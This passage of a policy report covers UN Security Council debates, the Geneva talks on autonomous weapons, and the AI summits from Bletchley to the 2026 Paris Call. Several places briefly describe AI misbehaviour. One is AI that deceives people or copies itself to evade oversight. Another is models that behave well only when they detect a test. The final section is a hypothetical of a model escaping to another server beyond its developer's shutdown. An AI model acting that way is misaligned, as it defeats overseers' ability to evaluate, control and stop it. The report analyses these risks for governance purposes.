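
### Statements instead of decisions

The meeting ended without a resolution. Supporters of Council involvement have got no further than a statement from a few members, which Slovenia issued with France, Denmark and Greece on 31 December 2025, the last day of its two-year term. According to the Stimson Center, an American research institute, the four governments said that the use of AI must comply with international law, including human rights law and the law of armed conflict. They promised to keep AI's effects on the Council's work under review, but took no position on who should govern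 the technology. The institute attributes this caution to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

Such a statement represents only the views of the governments that sign it. To express a view as a whole without passing a resolution, the Council issues a presidential statement, which all 15 members must accept. In October 2024, at Switzerland's suggestion, it issued one on the effects of scientific advances on peace and security. By early December 2026, it had not issued one devoted to AI.

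On 24 November 2026, under Latvia's presidency, the Council returned to the subject in a debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "credible and independent oversight". According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), the framework would include common minimum requirements for frontier systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards needed for those risks. He also wanted governments to hold AI companies accountable, as they do companies in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. The public trusts those technologies, he argued, because their makers have to answer for them. Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to create the framework within a year,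 by which time he will have left office.

Guterres stressed dangers closer to those raised at the earlier meetings. He began with weapons and nuclear command, then turned to falsehoods that make peace harder to negotiate, and ended with an uncontrolled race for AI that strains supplies of energy, water and minerals. But his remedy was aimed at frontier systems in general, and he wanted governments to build it through the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel. He told the Council that it had a special duty to stop competition over technology from destabilising the world, but he did not ask it to write the rules.

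### Can such a body govern AI?

The Council's membership is a weakness. The Stimson Center pointed out in 2025 that the permanent seats still reflect the world of 1945. No African or Latin American country has one, and neither does India. A Council rule on AI would bind more than 170 states that had no vote on it, many of which already complain that others are making the rules without them.

Elected members soften this a little, because the five permanent members need four more votes even when they all agree. States outside the Council can also usually speak in its open debates. Russia's complaint about Western dominance is weaker than it sounds. In September 2026 Western members held only six of the nine votes needed. They were the United States, Britain, France, Denmark, Greece and Latvia, and the United States was arguing against two of the other five. Russia could also veto anything they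 proposed. The broader complaint still holds, because states outside the Council cannot vote.

The veto is the more serious obstacle, because the United States and China lead in AI and each can block any order that would restrain that country. How much this matters depends on the order. A resolution modelled on the 2004 resolution could require every state to outlaw the use of AI to develop biological weapons. All five permanent members have already renounced such weapons by treaty, so none would have to give up anything it claims a right to.

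The 2004 resolution targeted terrorists and smugglers, whom no permanent member wanted to protect. A resolution requiring states to stop companies from training systems they cannot control would affect OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, and on Kratsios's account of American policy, the United States would almost certainly veto it. The Council is therefore better able to act against small groups that misuse AI than on the risk of losing control of AI, which France brought to it.

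Some supporters accept this but still think the Council is useful. A veto has political consequences, because since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate every time a permanent member casts one. Barrot calls the September meeting the first step in an effort that will take time. He and others also compare AI with nuclear energy, a precedent that suggests a more modest role for the Council. States created the International Atomic Energy Agency by a separate treaty, its inspectors do the technical work, and it reports serious violations to the Council. An AI agency could work the same way. But the Council would still be an unreliable enforcer. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea's nuclear programme.

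The Security Council's record on terrorism gives human rights advocates another reason for caution. After the attacks of September 2001, the Council ordered every state to act against terrorism but did not define it, and some governments used the resulting laws against their critics. The Council also required states to freeze the assets of suspects it listed, who at first could not see or answer the evidence against them. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled such a freeze against a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, because he had not had a hearing. A vague order to prevent the misuse of AI could likewise give a government a reason to monitor everyone who downloads a capable model.

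Security debates about AI can also address human rights. A system that nobody can control could violate anyone's rights, and nobody could order it to stop. The United Nations' official record shows that Guterres warned the Council about authoritarian surveillance and discrimination in 2023, and the four-country statement of 2025 cites human rights law. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, now uses the language of existential risk too. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that he told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI, and asked the countries that host the industry to agree on things the technology must never do.

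The two concerns still call for different protections. Keeping AI under human control is enough to address the fear of runaway systems, but it does not protect demonstrators from police who scan every face in the crowd, because the police fully control the AI they are using. A Council resolution on loss of control would protect the demonstrators only if it also limited what governments may do with the systems they control.

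## Autonomous weapons and military AI: why most states want a treaty and have none

Most government negotiations over weapons that choose their own targets have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), rather than in the Security Council. The CCW, a 1980 treaty, restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014. By November 2026 about 100 states wanted to negotiate binding rules, but the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus and agreed only to work until 2028 on an instrument that may be voluntary.

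### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks a target without further human intervention. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, treats target selection as the core of the definition. By this definition, a missile that flies to a building an officer has picked is not autonomous, and neither is decision-support software, which recommends targets for a person to approve.

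Armed forces have had some autonomous weapons for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against incoming missiles, the Patriot air defence system, and drones like the Harpy that circle over an area until they find a target. According to the legal scholar Sari (2026), militaries have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. With machine learning, weapons can now recognise more kinds of target in busier surroundings.

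The CCW's experts argued for years over how to define an autonomous weapon. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the resulting definition in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its maker designed it for. If an officer identifies a particular column of tanks and the weapon attacks that column, people have chosen the targets and the definition does not apply. If the officer orders the weapon to attack tanks in a district and the weapon selects which vehicles to hit, it is autonomous.

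This definition excludes much of the AI that armies already use to find targets. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. The US military reportedly aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If 100 officers shared that work, each would have six minutes per decision, and 20 officers would have just over a minute each. Someone approving recommendations that quickly may have little influence on the outcome, but the Geneva talks do not cover the software as long as a person makes the choice.

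### What the laws of war already require

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. These are the rules that matter most here:

- Distinction: attackers may target only fighters and military objects, and may not use a weapon that they cannot direct at a specific military target.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This test is more permissive than the human rights test of the same name, because it accepts that some civilians may die.
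- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to check the target, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.
- Responsibility: states answer for what their forces do, and courts can try individuals for war crimes.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any armoured vehicle it finds within ten square kilometres over the next two hours. On an empty plain, this raises few problems beyond those of a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. In a town, the drone has to tell a troop carrier from an armoured ambulance and recognise a crew that is trying to surrender.

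Proportionality is harder still to judge, because the value of destroying one vehicle depends on the state of the battle, and the number of civilians near it can change within seconds. The commander can judge it in advance only if she knows roughly what the drone will encounter, which is easier if she sends it to a smaller area for a shorter time. If a school bus stops beside the vehicle after launch, the drone or its operator must be able to abandon the attack.

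If the drone hits the bus anyway, the state is still responsible, but a prosecutor may have nobody to convict. War crimes usually require intent or something close to it. The commander may have had good reason to trust the drone, and the programmers did not choose the target. Many governments see this as an accountability gap. Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, Reuters, 2026). Ordinary missiles can create the same gap when they malfunction, but it could become much more common if armies rely on systems whose decisions nobody can explain afterwards.

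### Law, dignity, stability and advantage

Governments that start from the laws of war can reach opposite conclusions. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, according to a United Nations transcript. On this view, states need only test their weapons, train their soldiers and review each new system for legality. Some systems could reduce harm because machines do not panic or seek revenge, but governments have published too little battlefield evidence to establish that they do.

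The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, uses those same laws to argue for a treaty. A commander who cannot predict a weapon's effects cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate. General rules leave each army to decide how much unpredictability is acceptable, so the ICRC wants specific prohibitions.

An argument from human dignity goes further and holds that letting a machine kill a person because he fits a sensor profile is wrong even if the profile is accurate, because nobody has considered whether that person should die. The natural remedy is to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The philosopher Wood rejects a strong version of this argument and holds that armies may sometimes use weapons that attack without human oversight at the time. Artillery crews also kill people they never see, though supporters of the ban can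 reply that the crews at least decide where and when to fire. Human rights law is also relevant to the use of autonomous weapons by police and border guards, which the CCW does not cover because it applies only in armed conflict.

Other governments fear an arms race. Autonomous drones could become cheap enough for armed groups to buy, and autonomous weapons on opposite sides of a border could escalate a clash before either government understood what had happened. To reduce these dangers, rivals would need to agree on limits, ways to check compliance and ways to communicate in a crisis. Compliance is harder to check than it is for missiles, which inspectors can count, because a software update can make a remote-controlled drone autonomous without changing how it looks.

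The opposing argument is military advantage. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator, but an autonomous drone can keep operating without it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites this as a main reason for interest in autonomous weapons and notes that US policy does not prohibit them. A government that expects to fight a war soon will want its own rules or voluntary guidelines, which it can change when it needs to.

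The usual compromise is a two-tier treaty that bans some systems and regulates the rest, though proposals differ considerably in strength. The ICRC's *Future generations must be protected* (2024) calls for bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or are designed or used to target people, with binding limits on all others. According to *Autonomous Deadly Weapons*, Secretary-General Guterres recommended a treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war.

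Guterres's ban would mostly cover weapons that are already illegal, while the ICRC's would outlaw even an accurate system for hunting enemy soldiers, which front-line armies may want more than any other. The commander's drone could be lawful under both proposals if it attacked only military vehicles in a small area for a short time. If she reprogrammed it to look for individual soldiers, the ICRC's treaty would forbid it outright. In 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president jointly urged governments to finish negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026. Governments have now missed that deadline.

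### The talks and the words on human control

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, confirming that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people cannot hand their legal responsibility to machines.

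At the review conference of December 2021, the parties told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Two years later they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Leaving the instrument's nature open allowed governments that wanted a treaty to work on the same draft as governments that did not.

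The hardest dispute was over how much control people should keep. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December 2025 draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Control presumably requires that a person be able to direct or stop the weapon, but a government could argue that an officer exercises judgement simply by deciding to launch it. "Context-appropriate" lets the requirement vary, so a ship's crew could give a gun more autonomy against missiles than a pilot gives a drone over a city.

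The United States has consistently opposed adopting either this phrase or "meaningful human control", which campaigners prefer, as a fixed requirement, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The US military directive refers instead to "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In an earlier round of talks, both the United States and Russia objected to references to human control, according to *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. By September 2026 Russia called such control an important means of complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. A treaty written on that basis would endorse human control without requiring any particular amount of it.

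The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the transcripts from that month, the chair and the Turkish delegate both refer to "control and human judgment". If that is the final wording, the order may matter, because "human" then describes only the judgment, and a government could argue that software may provide the control. Türkiye also stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control over a weapon. Its delegate added that the text should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

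Much of the rest is more detailed. The ICRC (2026) welcomed provisions in the July draft that would prohibit using an autonomous weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also welcomed provisions setting out practical measures for human judgement and control. The agreed elements also cover legal reviews, accountability and ways to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life.

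In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". Austria's delegate complained that a few governments had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and had important paragraphs deleted. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) also described the report as significantly watered down. Still, Russia and the United States had joined a consensus on what an autonomous weapon is and what an instrument might contain, which gives future negotiators a starting point. But a government can accept every element and change nothing. Türkiye, for example, insisted that even the provisions with "must" only restate the obligations each state already has.

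In 2025, 42 states jointly declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By August 2026, the number had grown to more than 70, including 66 parties to the convention, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

### How the November conference ended

The review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites reports by Politico and the American broadcaster NPR that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the EU. Delegates got around this by negotiating informally.

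The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to the Guardian account in Bot Mutiny, diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the Americans were looking for a consensus.

Nearly 100, about 100 or more than 100 states favour binding rules, depending on the news report. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

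China and Iran were reportedly open to a new protocol. China would give up little by supporting one that follows its own 2022 proposal, which described unacceptable weapons by extreme features that an army has little reason to want, such as being impossible to stop once launched.

By Friday evening, when the talks had run past their deadline, a draft asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Negotiators argued over a few words through the night and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument under the laws of war, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The experts will report back in 2028.

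The new mandate is slightly stronger than the Friday draft because it calls for an instrument, which is an actual document. It also goes beyond the "possible measures" of 2021 and the "elements" of 2023. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had chaired the talks, welcomed a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The attempt to launch negotiations on a binding treaty collapsed, but the talks themselves continue, contrary to some reports.

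The majority accepted so little because it had more to lose from failure. The experts' mandate was ending, and without a decision the process would have had no agreed future. Governments content with existing law could accept that outcome, but those that wanted a treaty feared it. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria therefore softened their positions in the final hours, according to Stanciuc. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

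The CCW has sometimes made law despite requiring consensus. In 1995 its parties banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, and in 1996 they tightened the rules on mines. Their most recent protocol, adopted in 2003, covers clearing unexploded munitions. But blinding lasers were useful to few armies, whereas drones are now central to the war in Ukraine. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale.

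### Votes in the General Assembly

Large majorities in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, supported resolutions on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025. Austria introduced the first resolution with 43 other states. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports 164 votes for it in the Assembly's disarmament committee.

| Subject and stage | For | Against | Abstained |
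|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Autonomous weapons, full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Autonomous weapons, full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Military AI, full Assembly, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |

More states voted for these resolutions than want a treaty, because none of the resolutions launched treaty negotiations. The 2024 resolution set up informal consultations in New York in May 2025, open to states outside the CCW. Later that year, the Assembly only encouraged governments to "conduct further exchanges", which Stop Killer Robots found extremely disappointing.

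Russia voted against all four texts in the table. The United States supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but opposed the 2025 one under President Trump. Poland, the Baltic states and Ukraine abstained in 2024, although they usually vote with the rest of Europe. They were closest to the war and had the most reason to worry about rules that Russia might ignore.

The Netherlands and South Korea led the separate resolution on military AI. It covers the whole range of uses, including intelligence, logistics and software that recommends targets, and so includes systems that the CCW's definition leaves out. It affirms that international law applies to them and asks for governments' views, but it sets no limits. A 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command was more divisive, passing by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it.

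A majority in the UN General Assembly can start treaty negotiations as well as pass resolutions. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Governments could do the same with a treaty on autonomous weapons, though they would first need a text, and the states that voted no would not have to join. In September 2026 Russia, which would lose its veto if the talks moved to the Assembly, called discussion outside the current forum "counterproductive".

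### A treaty without the main producers

Governments can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did over landmines. The CCW's 1996 rules restricted anti-personnel mines without banning them, so Canada invited willing states to write their own treaty. They finished in a little over a year, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997. A similar group banned cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on later disarmament treaties, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months.

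The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but it still had considerable effects. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines almost ended. Even the United States hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991, although it was free to. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise settle a definition and make banks and component suppliers reluctant to deal with manufacturers. It could also stop its members from buying the banned types, which would leave countries that export drones with fewer customers.

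The comparison with mines has limits. Major armies could manage without anti-personnel mines, but many expect autonomy to determine who wins future wars. Campaigners could also photograph mines and the people they injured, and deminers could dig the mines up. But after a drone strike, investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or software selected the target.

The landmine treaty has weakened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave it in 2025 because of the threat from Russia. In 2024 the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was still a party. States that face a powerful enemy that has not joined a treaty may decide that it is too dangerous to stay in it themselves. The same countries would be unlikely to give up autonomous drones while Russia builds them.

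A treaty without the main producers would therefore do little for soldiers or civilians in a war between those producers. It would have more influence on the many states that have not yet bought autonomous weapons, and on what people elsewhere come to consider acceptable. That may be enough for the treaty's supporters, particularly if the alternative is to wait for Russia's consent. However, the leading military powers might use the treaty as an excuse to stop negotiating with its members. The 2028 mandate does not prevent governments from trying both routes at once.

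### Voluntary promises on military AI

Since 2023 some governments have pursued voluntary rules instead. In February of that year the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise to review the legality of their systems, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train operators, and test the systems throughout their life cycles. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China, Russia and India had not.

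The declaration covers decision-support software, and armies can apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. But it bans no weapon, and nobody checks whether governments keep their promises. The first version included a passage on maintaining human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed in November 2023 did not. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed human control over weapons in the same week as the 2026 conference in Geneva, where the United States still opposed a binding treaty.

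The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first in a parallel series of conferences, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed its "call to action". Israel attended but declined to sign, and the hosts did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

At the second meeting, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries supported a "blueprint for action". It was more specific than the first text and included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China took part but did not endorse it. At the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and this time the United States refused as well as China. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would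 like responsible limits but fears falling behind rivals who do not accept them.

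## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi, and the Paris Call

While support for the REAIM texts on military AI shrank, a separate series of AI summits attracted more governments. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the declaration of the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, ended with 88 endorsements, including those of the United States and China. All the summit declarations are soft law. As more governments joined, they wrote less about the danger that prompted the series, that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control.

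### Four hosts and four declarations

The summits have no fixed membership, so each host has chosen the guests and largely set the subject. Britain wanted to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). South Korea, which held the Seoul summit with Britain in May 2024, added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and made India co-chair. It invited almost 100 countries and more than a thousand people from companies and civil society, according to a French announcement that IEU Monitoring (2025) reproduced. India then named its own meeting the AI Impact Summit and concentrated on sharing AI's benefits.

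| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | 64, including international bodies | 88, later 91, including international bodies |
| Notable absences | None among those attending | China | United States, United Kingdom | None among the leading AI powers |
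| Catastrophic risk | Main commitment | Commitment, with specific dangers | Not mentioned | Not one of the seven pillars |
| Human rights | Background | An aim for leaders, background for ministers | A quality that AI should have | Not one of the seven pillars |
| Democracy | Not mentioned | An aim for leaders, not mentioned by ministers | Not mentioned | Not one of the seven pillars |
| Access | Background | One of three main goals | First priority | Main theme |

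The table separates subjects on which governments promised to do something from those they only welcomed or recognised. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to keep cooperating on the problem. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop national policies to deal with them. They also agreed that protecting human rights was urgent, but left it off the agenda. The declaration leaves out democracy, which probably made it easier for China and Saudi Arabia to accept.

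Two texts from Seoul support that guess, both in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". On the second day, ministers from a wider group that included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda adopted a statement that mentions human rights but not democracy.

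The ministers described the dangers more specifically than the Bletchley governments had. They named AI that helps private groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to define when such risks become severe and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley declaration but not this statement. China took part in the ministers' session, and it is unclear why it did not sign.

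In Paris, the governments made wider access to AI their first priority. They praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety but only took note of the promises companies had made there. They did not mention catastrophe or loss of control. But they wanted AI to be "human rights based", which is firmer than anything the Bletchley declaration says about human rights. They also promised to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity, which was the closest they came to discussing democracy.

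The preamble of the New Delhi declaration, reproduced in NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*, states that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". According to Bhavsar (2026) in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, the main subjects of the declaration's seven pillars include access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills, and secure and trusted systems. The declaration uses "democratising" AI to mean spreading computing power and other resources more widely, not anything about elections.

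The later hosts also used the summits to attract investment. President Macron announced €109 billion in planned AI investment in France as the Paris summit opened, and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the New Delhi summit had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found the week strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments. The summit disappointed some people who had hoped that middle-sized powers would gain more influence over a technology dominated by American and Chinese companies.

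The summits' focus therefore moved from safety towards growth and access, but not steadily. Governments described the dangers most precisely at the second summit, and the declaration from the first, at Bletchley, already had a passage on helping developing countries.

### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

The United States gave no immediate reason for refusing, according to Reuters. The best evidence of its reasons is Vice President Vance's speech at the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. He also objected to ideological bias in AI and to its use for censorship, consistent with his government's free-expression argument about election rules.

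Vance did not say which passages of the declaration were unacceptable. One was probably the commitment to start the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel, which the United States later opposed. The words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the declaration's title may also have bothered an administration that was cancelling diversity and climate programmes at home.

Britain gave almost the opposite reason. A government spokesperson, quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office said that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest, and denied that Britain was following the United States. Some observers doubted this, because Britain was trying to stay on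 good terms with the new US administration. But Britain signed separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, and its complaint about security fits its earlier policy. Three days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

France could hardly have satisfied both Britain and the United States. More detail on global governance might have persuaded Britain to join, but it would have given the United States another reason not to.

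A year later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, repeated there that it rejected global governance of AI. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration's principles as voluntary, and *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian government information portal Vikaspedia, notes the emphasis on national sovereignty. The United States could therefore sign without accepting any outside authority over its companies. The declaration's subject also suited the US government, which wanted other countries to buy American AI.

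### What companies promised, and what they did

The most concrete promises at the summits came from companies. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* sets out the main commitments. Each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures its models' risks and which risks it would consider "intolerable". It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risks below that level. The details were due before the Paris summit.

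The companies only partly kept their promise to publish frameworks. Several frameworks appeared in the last weeks before the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI produced a draft that applied to future models and did not finish it until August 2025. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted 12 companies that had published or updated a framework during 2025, compared with 20 that had accepted the commitments.

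Breaches of the promise not to build or release a model with intolerable risks are much harder to establish, because each company defines the limit, measures its own model against it and can revise it. For example, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public statement, but the clause weakens the commitment when competition makes it hardest to keep.

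The commitments also covered openness with governments and the public. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking them, because it had released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a detailed safety document only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, and no body had the authority to settle the dispute.

Governments also missed their own deadline. Ministers at Seoul had hoped to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this plan as the main result of the Seoul summit. The Paris declaration contains no thresholds.

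### The safety institutes and the scientific report

The summits also had a more durable result, a group of public bodies that test AI models. On the second day at Bletchley, the EU and the ten countries that later signed the Seoul leaders' declaration agreed with leading developers to work together on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants. Britain had just set up the first AI Safety Institute. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed, and in November 2024 ten members, including Kenya and the EU, started an international network.

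The institutes gave governments their own experts, who could check some of the companies' claims. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Neither institute could demand access or block a release, so the tests depended on the companies' cooperation.

Like the summit declarations, the institutes changed their emphasis. When Britain renamed its institute, the government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the network has also dropped "safety" from its name. Renaming an institute does not always mean that it will do less work on dangerous models. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share more information about frontier risks and to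 consider coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). But people worried about discriminatory software or police surveillance will get less help from an institute that focuses on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The Bletchley governments also commissioned a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and full editions of the International AI Safety Report followed before the Paris and New Delhi summits. About 30 countries and several international organisations nominated advisers to the project. Like the UN's panel, the report summarises research without recommending policies, but it began earlier and concentrates on general-purpose AI.

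The first full edition recorded deep disagreement over loss of control, which some experts considered implausible and others likely. The second reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass an evaluation and still be dangerous. This is a problem for the institutes and the companies' frameworks, which both rely heavily on such evaluations.

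### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, 21 months after its summit, France returned to the subject of AI safety. Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, some in Paris and others by video, and presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The meeting was not part of the summit series. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as supporters six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Four research and civil society groups also supported the call.

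The declaration stayed open for others to join. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added, but only nine companies. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, was missing without explanation.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google and Meta had both accepted the Seoul commitments. Google was also among the companies that accepted ten principles for "human-centred" AI in December, after a meeting hosted by King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Google's absence from the Paris list therefore does not reflect a general refusal to sign voluntary texts.

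The signatories made commitments in three areas. The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and loss of control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, using a standard format.

They also set out who is responsible for what. Developers will disclose the known risks of their models and support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They must be able to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Governments recognise the need for laws that clarify who is liable for large-scale damage.

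Finally, the signatories want faster warnings about serious incidents. They recognise the value of better reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments commit more firmly to providing confidential channels for whistleblowers and protecting them from retaliation.

The declaration does not mention "human rights" or "democracy". Its signatories present AI almost entirely as a matter of safety and economic progress, though the whistleblower channels could protect some people's rights in practice.

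### An escaped model under the Paris Call

Suppose a company that signed the commitments is testing a new model internally, and the model copies itself to someone else's server. The company should be able to shut down the original, but its promise doesn't cover the copy, because the company no longer controls it.

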